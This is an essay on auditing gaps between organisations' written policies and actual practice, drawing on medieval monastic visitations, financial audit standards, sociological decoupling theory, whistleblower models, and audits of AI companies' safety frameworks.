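# Auditing the gap between written policy and actual practice in organisations

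## What it means to audit practice against written policy

Members of an organisation often don't follow its written policies. In an audit of practice against written policy, someone, usually from outside the organisation, checks where the two differ and by how much. Abbots audited one another's monasteries this way in the thirteenth century. Accountants and government inspectors now do the same to companies, and researchers have recently written about how to audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

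Hailes Abbey, a Cistercian monastery in Gloucestershire, is a small and fairly clear example of practice departing from written policy. The Rule of St Benedict, which Cistercian monks followed, has them all sleep in one place, and Hailes began in the mid-thirteenth century with a shared dormitory. A hundred years later, monks commonly lived in individual cells. In 1394 the monks at Hailes were ordered not to sleep in private chambers, but according to English Heritage's *The Misbehaving Monks of Hailes Abbey* they apparently took no notice.

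The order was not new. In 1335 Pope Benedict XII, himself a Cistercian, had tried to settle the matter for every house with his constitution *Fulgens sicut stella*, excerpts of which the Trappist order (OCSO) publishes in English. It required all monks except the sick and certain officials to sleep in the dormitory. Houses had three months to destroy any cells they had built, and visitors (the abbots or other superiors who came to inspect) had to make sure they did. Cistercian abbots criticised the reform within a few years, as McGuire recounts in *The Cistercians in the later Middle Ages*, and it did not take hold. In *Relaxation of the Rule*, Platt points to divided dormitories and private chambers in monastic buildings across late medieval Britain, so Hailes was probably typical.

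Yet Victoria County History's *Houses of Cistercian monks* (1907) says that Herman of Stratford, the abbot who inspected Hailes in 1394, "found but little to criticize". If both accounts describe the same visit, as seems likely, a monastery could be in ongoing breach of a papal order and still receive a good report.

Written policy here means the rules, commitments and procedures that an organisation has formally adopted, and practice means what its members do. A policy-practice gap is a difference between what the written policy requires and what members do. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on the policy's exact wording. For example, Benedict XII let the sick sleep in the infirmary and officials in places of their own, so a visitor who found an empty bed in the dormitory had not necessarily found a gap. If the wording is loose enough to cover almost any conduct, nobody can show a gap.

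*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An outside auditor is a person or body that does this without being part of the organisation. An audit is a narrower task than judging whether an organisation does good or harm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that audits compare performance with expected behaviour, which someone must first spell out.

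### Kinds of gap

The cells at Hailes are an example of members ignoring a rule. The rule was clear and the cells were built of wood or stone, so the visitor could readily see the breach. Gaps like this are easy to find but may be very hard to close.

Members can also follow a rule only on paper. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* gives an invented but plausible example. A firm uses an AI tool to sort customer complaints, some of them about safety, and a reviewer asks why one complaint got a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of who governs what, but no dated record connecting the complaint, the tool's output, any human check and the final decision. No one can therefore tell whether staff carried out the policy in this case. Raji and colleagues see a similar danger in the certificates that companies obtain for environmental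 and social responsibility, where the standards are so broad that certification risks becoming empty talk.

A different problem arises when people follow a procedure faithfully but it fails to achieve its purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition software from many vendors. Raji and colleagues report that it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, and so for many years it overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Strictly speaking, there is no gap between policy and practice in such a case, and an auditor hired only to check compliance would have passed the tests. The gap is between the policy and its purpose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the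 same distinction. A compliance review checks whether a company does what its policy requires, while an adequacy review checks whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, would be enough to control the risk.

Finally, an organisation can close a gap by changing the rule to fit the conduct. Benedict XII's constitution banned meat everywhere in a Cistercian monastery except the common infirmary, and punished offenders with three days on bread and water. Houses then obtained exemptions by pleading a shortage of vegetables or their duties to guests. By the late fifteenth century local customs differed so much that the order's General Chapter, its governing assembly, asked the papacy for new regulations, and in 1475 Sixtus IV allowed it to adapt its rules to the times. Abstinence from meat was gone by the end of the century, according to The Cistercians in Yorkshire's *Relaxation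 of the rules*. Sometimes practice overrode a rule without anyone changing the text. When Pope Alexander VII called in 1666 for a digest of the order's statutes, he left out those "repealed by contrary usage", in the words of OCSO's *In suprema*.

An auditor who compares today's conduct only with today's text will miss earlier changes to the rules, and so needs the old versions and their dates. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Other revisions are made openly. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, though hostile to the company, acknowledges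 that its chief science officer explained the reasons to *Time* magazine. Organisations have good reasons to revise rules, and a revision by itself is not evidence of a breach. An auditor would want to know whether the conduct changed before the text did.

### Where the evidence comes from

An auditor can read documents, examine records of past cases, watch people work, and ask them questions. Financial auditors have well-developed rules on how far to trust each of these. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules. Its standard *AS 1105* concerns company accounts, but most of the cautions in it apply just as well to a monastery or a laboratory.

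Documents such as the policy itself, organisation charts and board minutes are easy to collect and show what should happen. Homewood and colleagues think that a review of only these documents might not detect that staff had drifted from the policy, because they are too general, and that it would reveal nothing about safety culture. A document's source also affects its reliability. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and does not expect auditors to be experts at detecting forged documents.

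Records of past cases are closer to actual practice, since each one reflects something somebody did. An auditor might take a set of payments and check that each has an authorising signature. In an article for The Regulatory Review, the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a version of this, called a "proof drill", for organisations that use AI in their decisions. The examiner names one recent case, and the organisation has a short time to produce the file. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, adjusted up or down according to the risk. The file must contain the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all timestamped. It must also identify the version of the system in use at the time, including its instructions and main settings, and show the approval for any important change to them. The examiner should be able to see where the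 key inputs came from, who was responsible for review, and what that person checked.

Bouzoukas is careful to say that an organisation that cannot produce the file has shown a weakness in its controls, which it should repair before a second test, but has not been caught in wrongdoing. The short notice matters because a firm with three months to prepare can write the records it lacks. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who selects particular items for testing may not project the results onto the rest, so a single good file does not show how often staff follow the policy. It shows even less if the organisation picks the case, because it will presumably pick a tidy one. The method also misses conduct that leaves no record. Homewood and colleagues expect that some staff, knowing that reviewers will read their messages, would move sensitive discussions to channels that nobody can search.

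Direct observation does not depend on anyone's paperwork, but people behave differently when an inspector is in the room. The PCAOB warns of this and adds that an observation is evidence only of the moment at which the auditor makes it. The problem is more serious for behaviour than for physical conditions, which are harder to change for an inspection. It is easier, for example, for monks to kneel more deeply for a day or two while the visiting abbot is in the choir than to take down the walls of their cells.

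The remaining method is to question the organisation's members, who know which rules everyone skips, what happened on the night the usual person was away, and which forms people fill in afterwards from memory. Homewood and colleagues value staff interviews for this undocumented knowledge, and note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may also say nothing because they fear retaliation, are loyal to colleagues, or doubt that speaking will change anything. Some will be wrong about what happens in the next department. The PCAOB holds that asking a company's own staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works.

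The four sources are most useful when compared with each other. When one contradicts another, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter. In a search for gaps between policy and practice, the contradiction is often the finding itself. For example, a procedure manual describes a weekly check and the log has an entry for every week, but the technician who supposedly made the entries has never heard of the check. Collecting more evidence of one type does not have the same effect, and fifty policy documents are hardly better than five.

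### Who does the auditing

The least independent arrangement is internal audit, in which an organisation's own staff check their colleagues. These auditors know the organisation and have access to most of it, but they work for the people whose decisions they criticise. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which they say dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models while these models were becoming central to its product plans.

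Auditors from a peer or parent body are a little more removed from the organisation they inspect. Hailes Abbey, for example, was exempt from inspection by the local bishop, but the abbot of its mother house, Beaulieu, visited regularly, and Herman of Stratford came in 1394 on behalf of the whole Cistercian order. Such visitors know the rule because they have lived under it, but they also have a stake in the order's reputation and may be breaking the same rules in their own houses. Even so, in 1442 the abbots of Waverley and Beaulieu censured Hailes for disregarding the order's financial rules and for a general slackening of discipline. A modern counterpart is the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which reviews nuclear power plants and keeps the results confidential.

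Companies more often pay an outside firm. The firm brings expertise and some distance, but it also wants the client to hire it again. Homewood and colleagues expect this to make its verdicts more lenient, though they think its need to protect its own reputation pushes the other way. Control over publication matters as much as the fee. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and then managed the release of the results, which led to conflicting accounts of them. People in the trade would call this arrangement a third-party audit, though some definitions don't count an auditor paid by the company as external.

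State inspectors do not depend on the organisation for their income, and the law may let them demand entry and papers, but they tend to lack staff. According to Raji and colleagues, public inspections usually seem to start from a complaint or an estimate of risk and do not cover everyone. Raji and colleagues also report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own limited test data when assessing medical devices that use AI.

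### Auditing conduct and testing products

Auditing how an organisation's members behave is different from testing what it makes. Around 1300, Hailes Abbey sold about twenty sacks of wool a year, and a merchant could have graded every fleece without learning where the monks slept. Auditing and testing are easy to confuse in AI, where most outside scrutiny has consisted of testing particular models.

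Brundage and colleagues describe an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and then draws a conclusion about the whole. They call one form of this error portfolio blindness. A developer has many models at any time, including research versions that only its own staff use and variants for particular customers, perhaps with fewer restrictions. An auditor may establish that the best-known public product is well controlled and never see a riskier system. Product tests are evidence of conduct when the policy is about the product, since a safeguard that fails under test is not doing what the company promised. But they cannot show who approved a release, or whether the staff responsible had read the results beforehand.

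The written policy that matters most for AI developers is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with one by May 2025. Typically the company commits to certain safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way. The people who apply the framework know whether they have kept to it, but customers, governments and many of the company's own employees do not, and they can rarely find out from public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating required. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework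 but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. In July a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a model in use inside OpenAI looked as if it had reached the higher "Critical" level, but the lawyer could only ask whether the company disagreed. Outsiders can more easily check a commitment to publish something, because they can see when it is missing. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not released risk assessments it had committed to publishing, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Even if the assessments had appeared on time, readers would have had to take the company's word that its staff did the work described in them.

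## Theories of why the gap arises and when members reveal it

### Rules adopted for outsiders

An organisation can gain from adopting a rule that its members don't follow. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation. Earlier theorists assumed that organisations draw up rules and charts to coordinate work, but researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that members often broke the rules and never carried out many of the decisions. Meyer and Rowan argued that formal rules kept spreading anyway because they gave organisations legitimacy. Courts, funders, professional bodies and the public expect a proper hospital or university to have certain departments and procedures. An organisation that has them gets support more easily and can better defend itself against a charge of negligence, even if those departments and procedures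 do nothing for the work.

General rules often suit particular cases badly. A compulsory curriculum, for example, may be wrong for the pupils in the room. Enforcing every such rule would slow the work, and measuring the work's results would create a public record of failure, so managers tend to keep the rules and let staff decide among themselves what to do. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal rule but daily work goes on without regard to it. Goals also become vaguer. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a hospital that defines its goal as treating patients and tries to ignore data on how many it cures.

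A decoupled organisation still runs in an orderly way because people inside and outside it assume everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Colleagues don't look closely at one another's work, and they overlook oddities. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. They think committed members often put extra effort into making things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall.

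Inspections threaten the assumption of good faith, so Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to keep them few and ceremonial, and outsiders to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices often accept credentials at face value because this keeps the relationship more stable than real inspection would. The abbot who found little to criticise at Hailes in 1394 may have been cooperating in this way, though he may also have been short of time.

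Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing them to show control over their managers. Some firms that formally adopted share buyback programmes carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic. Such a gap may or may not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Members will probably be willing to talk to an auditor about an unplanned gap, but no single member may be able to describe all of it.

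The people who demand a rule may not want members to follow it either. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, question the literature's standard assumption that policymakers are sincere. A regulator who wanted only the appearance of control would have little use for an auditor who checked what members actually did.

Decoupling is usually described as a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think this description hides a more common and more consequential problem. Organisations are under growing pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies, and many now have a gap between means and ends, in which members carry out the policy but its connection to the goal is obscure, as with the US face-recognition tests. Bromley and Powell argue that monitoring such activities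 makes an organisation's internal structure more complex, keeps the organisation constantly reforming, and often diverts resources from its main goals.

An auditor can widen the gap between practice and purpose, because concrete, uniform rules are easier to check but leave members less room to adapt the work to its purpose. An organisation may therefore close the gap between policy and practice but do work that serves its purpose less well.

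### Sensible departures from the rules

Safety researchers have a more favourable view of people who depart from procedures. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, contrasts work as imagined, which is what should happen under the conditions the rule-writers had in mind, with work as done, which is what people do in a concrete situation. The two differ, according to the white paper, because complex systems change before anyone can finish describing them. Written instructions are therefore always incomplete, and staff must adjust to get anything done. These adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes, so managers who try to eliminate them will lose some of the good outcomes.

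The white paper reports that airlines had 75 accidents in 2012, or about one for every 500,000 flights, and credits this record to the ability of pilots, controllers and engineers to adjust their work. The figures show that flying is very safe, but not how much of that safety comes from these adjustments and how much from aviation's many strict procedures.

Hospitals have many rules that fit the work badly. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), an article about nurses, blames workarounds on rules and technologies designed without consulting the people who deliver care. The workarounds then add to the complexity that the rules were supposed to reduce. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* (2016) argues that some mismatch between protocol and everyday work will always exist. If this is right, an auditor who reports every mismatch as a failure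 will include many trivial findings.

But a departure that works can still be dangerous. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026) describes how clinicians work around badly designed software until doing so becomes routine and nobody regards it as a sign of risk. Managers then take the absence of incidents as proof that there is no problem. When a patient is harmed, attention often goes to whoever acted last.

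Airline investigators assume that their knowledge of practice is incomplete, and they take even small discrepancies seriously. *Safety analysis over time* (2017) gives the example of mechanics replacing bolts in a different order from the one in the manual. The investigators study how mechanics really do the job and re-examine the manual, without deciding beforehand which is at fault. An auditor of any organisation could do the same, and members might speak more freely to someone who was prepared to find fault with the rule.

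Members may also describe their work differently from how they do it. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, gives several reasons, including ignorance of the work, the difficulty of explaining technical details, and fear of the consequences. Better questions can help with the first two, but fear depends on members' incentives.

### What a controller can check

Auditors depend on members' accounts more for some kinds of work than for others. *Markets, bureaucracies and clans* (Ouchi, 1980) argues that how people are controlled depends on how hard their performance is to judge and how far their goals differ from the organisation's. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2015) uses a related scheme, based on whether the controller can measure results and understands how the work produces them. Controllers can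 steer members by measuring their results (output control), watching how they work (process control), or relying on shared norms and peer pressure (clan control).

| Can the controller measure results? | Does the controller understand the work? | Suitable control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Output or process | A Moon landing |
| Yes | No | Output | Choosing stock for a fashion shop |
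| No | Yes | Process | Making tin cans |
| No | No | Clan | A research laboratory |

Managers can judge work by its results or by watching how it is done. The owner of a fashion shop may not know what makes a good buyer, but can count the dresses left over at the end of the season. A supervisor in a tin-can plant who sees each step done properly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Neither method works well in a research laboratory, because no set of rules reliably leads to discoveries and decades may pass before anyone can tell how much a discovery was worth. Laboratory managers therefore choose people carefully, which Inauen and colleagues call input control, and rely on them to hold one another to professional norms.

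An outside auditor is also a controller, but usually understands the work less well than the organisation's own managers. This matters most in a clan, whose members know the working rules from stories and habits that a newcomer may need years to learn. An auditor with only a week has to ask them. Clan members are also strongly loyal to one another, and because they correct each other slowly and indirectly, the whole group can drift a long way from its original standards. An outside check is therefore probably most useful where members have the most reason to protect each other from it. Monasteries are one example. When Inauen and colleagues tested the theory on Catholic religious communities, those without scandals relied strongly on process and clan control in their inspections.

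Ouchi's condition that a clan's members must largely share the organisation's goals can become harder to meet as the organisation grows. A laboratory of thirty friends may manage with shared norms. If it grows to three thousand employees, many of them hired in the last year, it may still rely on those norms even though half the staff have never absorbed them.

### A member's decision to speak

Suppose that an auditor privately asks a member about a breach that the member knows of. The member can tell the truth or say that all is well. In a simple model, the member discloses if

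*cV* + *H* > *qR* + *L* + *G*

On the left, *c* is the chance that speaking will change anything, *V* is how much the member values the change, and *H* is the value of having been honest. On the right, *q* is the chance that the organisation identifies the speaker, *R* is the harm from retaliation, *L* is what the member loses by being disloyal to colleagues, and *G* is what the member loses by revealing their own guilt. Nobody does this sum explicitly, and the terms are hard to measure. The model is useful mainly for working out what an auditor can change.

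Setting the other terms aside, suppose a member rates the harm of retaliation at 100 and the benefit of correcting the breach at 20. If the chance of identification (*q*) is 10%, the expected harm from speaking is 10, so the member will speak only if the chance of a correction (*c*) is above 50%. An organisation that ignored the last three complaints has pushed *c* well below 50% without threatening anyone. An auditor can raise *c* by pointing to past corrections and lower *q* by protecting identities.

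Guilt is a problem because the people who know most about a breach often took part in it. Promising leniency to those who come forward reduces *G* but may annoy members who kept the rule. Some members think loyalty means keeping quiet, but others think reporting the problem is the best thing they can do for the organisation, and for them *L* is negative.

Members also consider what others will do. If a colleague is going to report the breach anyway, a member has less reason to take the risk. But a second witness makes the first more credible, and management will find it harder to punish five people than one. Which effect is stronger depends on how much evidence the auditor needs before acting. If one report is enough, each member may wait for somebody else to make it, but if several are needed, members will be reluctant to report unless they expect others to do so too.

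Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show that the fear of being the only accuser can badly distort reports. They model one potential abuser and several potential victims. If conviction brings severe punishment, the abuser has reason to limit the number of victims, since each could become an accuser. A real victim therefore infers that the others probably have nothing to report, and becomes less willing to speak. People who were not abused but might accuse the abuser for another reason have less reason to expect to be the only accuser. In the extreme case, reports carry almost no information about who is guilty, and abuse is frequent. One of the remedies they derive is milder punishment. They reach a similar result in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) for a court that pools accusations and punishes severely if it decides that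 the accused committed at least one offence, without specifying which.

The argument applies best to wrongs done to people one at a time, such as harassment. If eight people saw the same breach, each knows that seven others could confirm it, so a true report is more likely to be backed by others. If penalties are severe, witnesses might still stay silent out of loyalty or because of their own guilt.

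### How many members to ask

In a hypothetical community of 40 members, 8 know of a breach, and each of them would independently disclose it with probability 0.15 if asked in private. If an auditor asks all 40, the probability that all 8 stay silent is 0.85⁸, or about 27%. The chance that at least one discloses the breach is therefore about 73%, even though each witness is very likely to stay silent.

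If the auditor asks only 10 members chosen at random, the sample will include two who know, on average, and about 8% of the time it will include none. Averaged over all possible samples, the chance of disclosure is about 27%. To restore the 73% chance with ten interviews, the auditor would have to raise each witness's willingness to speak from 0.15 to about 0.57, which seems much harder than holding thirty more interviews.

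If the eight decide together whether to speak, and the group speaks with probability 0.15, the chance falls to 15% however many people the auditor asks, provided that at least one of them is a witness. Deciding together has just as large an effect on how far the auditor can trust silence. The last column of the table assumes that the auditor initially thought a breach as likely as not, and that nobody makes false reports.

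| Arrangement | Chance that someone discloses | Chance of a breach if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 asked, witnesses decide separately | 73% | 21% |
| 10 asked at random, witnesses decide separately | 27% | 42% |
| All 40 asked, witnesses decide together | 15% | 46% |

If witnesses have agreed on what to say, an auditor learns almost nothing from forty interviews in which nobody discloses a gap. Even partial coordination greatly reduces the chance of disclosure. If the eight witnesses belong to two teams of four and each team decides as a unit, that chance is only 28%.

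Witnesses can also lose their independence without conspiring. Suppose the community has a tolerant head half the time, when each witness speaks with probability 0.3, and a vindictive one the other half, when nobody speaks. Each witness still speaks with an average probability of 0.15, but the chance of disclosure drops from 73% to 47%. Anything that influences all the witnesses at once lowers the chance in this way, such as a frightening manager, a briefing from the legal department, or general distrust of the auditor. The 73% is therefore close to the best the auditor could hope for with witnesses this reluctant.

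Interviewing everyone helps most when several people know about the gap. If only two of 40 members know, interviewing all 40 gives a 28% chance of hearing about the gap, and if only one knows, the chance is 15%. Secrets confined to a few senior people are therefore much harder to uncover this way than habits that many people have noticed. Interviewing everyone also protects those who speak. If an auditor interviews one technician on Tuesday and demands the maintenance log on Wednesday, everyone knows who talked. After forty interviews of the same length, managers would find it much harder to tell.

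Interviewing more members takes more of the auditor's time and also makes a false accusation more likely. If each of the 40 members has a 2% chance of making one, whether from malice or misunderstanding, an auditor who interviews all of them has a 55% chance of hearing at least one, compared with 18% for ten interviews. The auditor should therefore check any accusation against the records and the physical evidence before treating it as a finding.

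### Hiding who spoke

Even after a private interview, an auditor can reveal what someone said by acting on it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this problem as a game between a principal, who can intervene, an agent, who may misbehave, and a monitor, who sees what the agent does. The agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor reports misconduct and never otherwise, an intervention proves to the agent that the monitor reported it. Only monitors who report then face retaliation, so the principal will soon stop receiving reports.

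Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the principal must garble the information by adding deliberate noise, so that an intervention no longer proves that anyone spoke. For example, a head office might investigate 80% of the branches where someone reports a problem and 20% of those where nobody does. If there are reports from 15% of branches, only about 41% of investigations will follow a report. A local manager who punishes staff after every investigation will therefore often punish people who kept quiet. If head office investigated every report and nothing else, speaking would raise the chance of retaliation from 0 to 1. With the noise, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8, so the threat gives members less reason to keep silent. The drawback is that head office ignores a fifth of the reports and spends time on branches where nobody complained.

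The auditor can instead add the noise when recording answers. For example, a computer could change each "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2, with everyone aware of this. A recorded "yes" would then no longer show that the member accused anyone. The auditor can still work out the true share of yes answers by subtracting 0.2 from the recorded share and dividing by 0.8. If the recorded share is 36%, the true share is about 20%. Researchers have since tried these garbled surveys in a field experiment.

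In the community of 40, however, this only works if the protection makes members much more willing to speak. With no real disclosures, the computer would produce 8 yes answers on average, and the count would commonly vary by two or three. At the original willingness of 0.15, the witnesses would add about one more, which the auditor could not distinguish from chance. If all eight witnesses answered truthfully, the average would rise to about 14, which the auditor would easily notice. Garbling is thus better for estimating how common a problem is than for finding a single breach. A recorded "yes" also contains no details, so an auditor who needs names and dates still has to persuade someone to talk.

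Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that a principal can use unverifiable reports to judge whether a policy is working, if the principal accounts for how the policy affects reporting. Complaints may fall after a crackdown because there is less misconduct or because there is more intimidation. They may rise after a new anonymous channel opens simply because people have begun to trust it.

### Objections to inspection

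The economist Bruno Frey, one of Inauen's co-authors, has long argued that control can destroy the willingness it is meant to support. Economists call this motivation crowding. People who keep a rule because they believe in it may take an inspection as a sign of distrust and put in less effort, or misbehave more. Managers may then supervise them more closely, which offends them further. Meyer and Rowan also thought that inspection lowered morale, but they attributed this to the public doubt it cast on everyone's competence and good faith.

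The size of this effect seems to depend on how members see the inspection. Inauen and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, say that controls do less damage when members understand them and find them useful, and when the controllers are fair and consistent. An inspector who asks what gets in the way of the work, and acts on the answers, may even strengthen commitment. The objection is weaker where members already ignore the rule, since there is little willing compliance to lose, and strongest against constant surveillance of conscientious people. A private interview every year or two is much less intrusive, but it could still do harm if the auditor treats it as an interrogation.

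Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a different objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread rapidly through British hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that auditors rarely examine the work itself, because it is too complex or too large, and instead check the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable. They write procedures, set targets and keep records that an auditor can easily check. Some give the job to a compliance office while everyone else works as before, which is decoupling again. In others the audit makes the work worse, because staff focus on what leaves a record. In both cases the audit gives the public reassurance that the evidence does not justify.

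Power did not measure how often this happens. Some of the paperwork is also useful, since a dated record of who approved a decision helps managers as well as auditors. The criticism applies less to auditors who question members directly, because the technician who has never heard of the weekly check can reveal that a perfect log is false. But organisations can prepare people for an audit as well as records. If managers hand out approved answers beforehand, auditors may hear only the organisation's official account, even in forty interviews.

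## The records of monastic visitations, 1200 to 1540

For more than three centuries, bishops in western Europe inspected monasteries by questioning the members one at a time in private. A clerk wrote down what each monk or nun said, and the bishop left written orders to correct the faults he found. Enough of these notes survive to show what members told the bishop, what some withheld, and how he responded.

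Visitation was older than the surviving records. Dolnikowski, in *Episcopal Registers and the Visitation Process in England and France*, traces a list of visitation questions back to the early tenth century. Bishops later lost interest, but in the thirteenth century several popes pressed them to resume visitations after failing to reform the Benedictine monasteries in other ways. In theory a bishop had to visit the main religious houses of his diocese at least once every three years, but around 1500 the bishops of Norwich visited every six years, according to *Monastic Visitations on the Eve of the Reformation*, an 1889 review of the Norwich records in The Spectator.

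### A bishop's visitation, step by step

The bishop first sent a letter that gave the date and told the head of the house to have everyone present. The head often had to return a certificate showing that he had done so. On the day, the community met the bishop at the church door and led him to the altar while the bells rang and the organ played. After a service they moved to the chapter house, the room where the community did its business, and listened to a sermon.

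The head of the house then swore obedience, produced the certificate, the foundation charter and proof of election, and reported on discipline and money. Visitors sometimes followed up missing documents. When William Alnwick, bishop of Lincoln, visited the nuns of Gracedieu in January 1441, he found that their prioress had no written evidence that her election had been confirmed, so he held a separate inquiry into her title. His clerks' working notes for 1437 to 1447 are among the best records of how visitors worked. Thompson (1919) edited and explained them in *Visitations of Religious Houses in the Diocese of Lincoln*.

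Next the bishop sent everybody out and called the members back separately to answer on oath in private. The questions followed the Rule and the house's statutes, but the bishop also invited complaints, and a few members brought theirs in writing. At Peterborough Abbey, which had 44 monks in 1437, Alnwick and two of his clerks divided the monks among themselves and heard them in different parts of the building. Some visitors questioned the members of large houses in small groups, as Dolnikowski notes, and so lost much of the benefit of privacy.

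Clerks called the answers *detecta*, the things disclosed. The answers the bishop accepted became the *comperta*, the things found. He had the results read out to the whole community and put charges to the individuals concerned. Later he sent injunctions, written orders for correction. These carried a threat of excommunication, and the house had to keep them permanently as part of its law. Thompson stresses that they were not fatherly advice. Well-drafted injunctions named nobody, so that a monk who skipped services years later could not argue that the order applied only to someone else.

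At his next visit, a bishop could check whether the house had obeyed his orders. Eudes Rigaud, archbishop of Rouen, kept a register of his visitations from the late 1240s until he left on crusade in 1269. In it he had noted his order forbidding the nuns of St Aubin to admit anyone without his permission, so when he returned in March 1259 he could easily establish that they had disobeyed. The sixteen nuns had admitted a knight's daughter, whose father had endowed them with a hundred shillings a year. They pleaded poverty. Rigaud ordered them to send the girl home and imposed penances on the nuns and on their prioress, who had been away.

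### How an accusation became a finding

Thompson insists on the difference between *detecta*, the disclosures members made, which were only testimony, and *comperta*, the findings, which were the bishop's own judgement. The notes show part of how disclosures became findings. Clerks wrote the name or office of the person accused in the margin beside each disclosure. At Ankerwyke Priory they also numbered the disclosures, and when a second nun made the same complaint they referred back to the first, so the bishop could quickly see how many witnesses he had.

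The bishop could also look at the accounts and service books, or call more witnesses. At Fotheringhay in 1438, the members of a college of priests complained about their lay steward, and Alnwick's clerks listed witnesses for a special inquiry into his conduct. Visitors sometimes disbelieved what they heard. At Lisieux, Rigaud recorded that a man had a bad reputation over a tailor's wife, and Rigaud wrote that he had not believed certain stories about other people.

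A finding against an individual was still not a conviction. The accused heard the charge and could admit or deny it. Those who denied it might have to undergo compurgation, which meant bringing a set number of colleagues to swear to their good character. Those who failed were punished under church law. Colleagues who swore falsely risked their own reputations, but a popular offender could presumably still find enough friends to swear. The loyalty that discouraged monks from reporting offences could therefore also help to clear those who were accused.

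It is hard to say how thoroughly bishops tested disclosures. Thompson concedes that clerks often used the two terms interchangeably. Bishops also had little time. In under six weeks in the summer of 1440, Alnwick visited nine religious houses in person and sent a deputy to a tenth. A visitor who questioned 32 people in a ten-hour day would have had about nineteen minutes for each. That is long enough to hear a complaint but not to investigate it, although a bishop could adjourn a difficult case for months and send someone back to finish it.

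### Who paid for the visit

The house being visited owed the visitor a *procuration*, which at first meant food and lodging for him and his household and later often meant money. Rigaud carefully noted who had borne his expenses each day. Houses complained that bishops brought too many people or charged more than the hospitality would have cost. Dolnikowski cites a canon of the Fourth Lateran Council (1215) that limited an archbishop to fifty mounted attendants.

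Some bishops collected the full visitation fee from a very poor house and then gave most of it back, because payment set a legal precedent and a bishop who failed to collect might lose the right to visit again. The fee probably did less to encourage leniency than a modern auditor's fee does, since a monastery could not hire a different bishop. But it gave visitors a reason to come that had nothing to do with reform. In January 1441 Alnwick stopped at Garendon, a Cistercian abbey he had no power to inspect, only to claim the hospitality that such houses owed a new bishop on his first arrival.

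### Inspection within the Cistercian order

The Cistercians were exempt from visitation by bishops and inspected each other. Every abbey was visited once a year by the abbot of its mother house, the monastery that had founded it. *Cistercian administration*, from The Cistercians in Yorkshire, describes the procedure set out in the order's handbook. The visitor asked about services, silence, diet, and the care of guests and the sick. He looked for debts and made sure that the house owned a copy of the latest statutes. Every monk could talk to him in private. His findings went into a parchment document, which the house kept and had read aloud three times a year.

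Under the handbook, visitors were to encourage the monks rather than oppress them. A visitor could dismiss unworthy officials and under-age novices alone, but he had to take advice before deposing an abbot and consult senior monks before punishing or expelling anyone.

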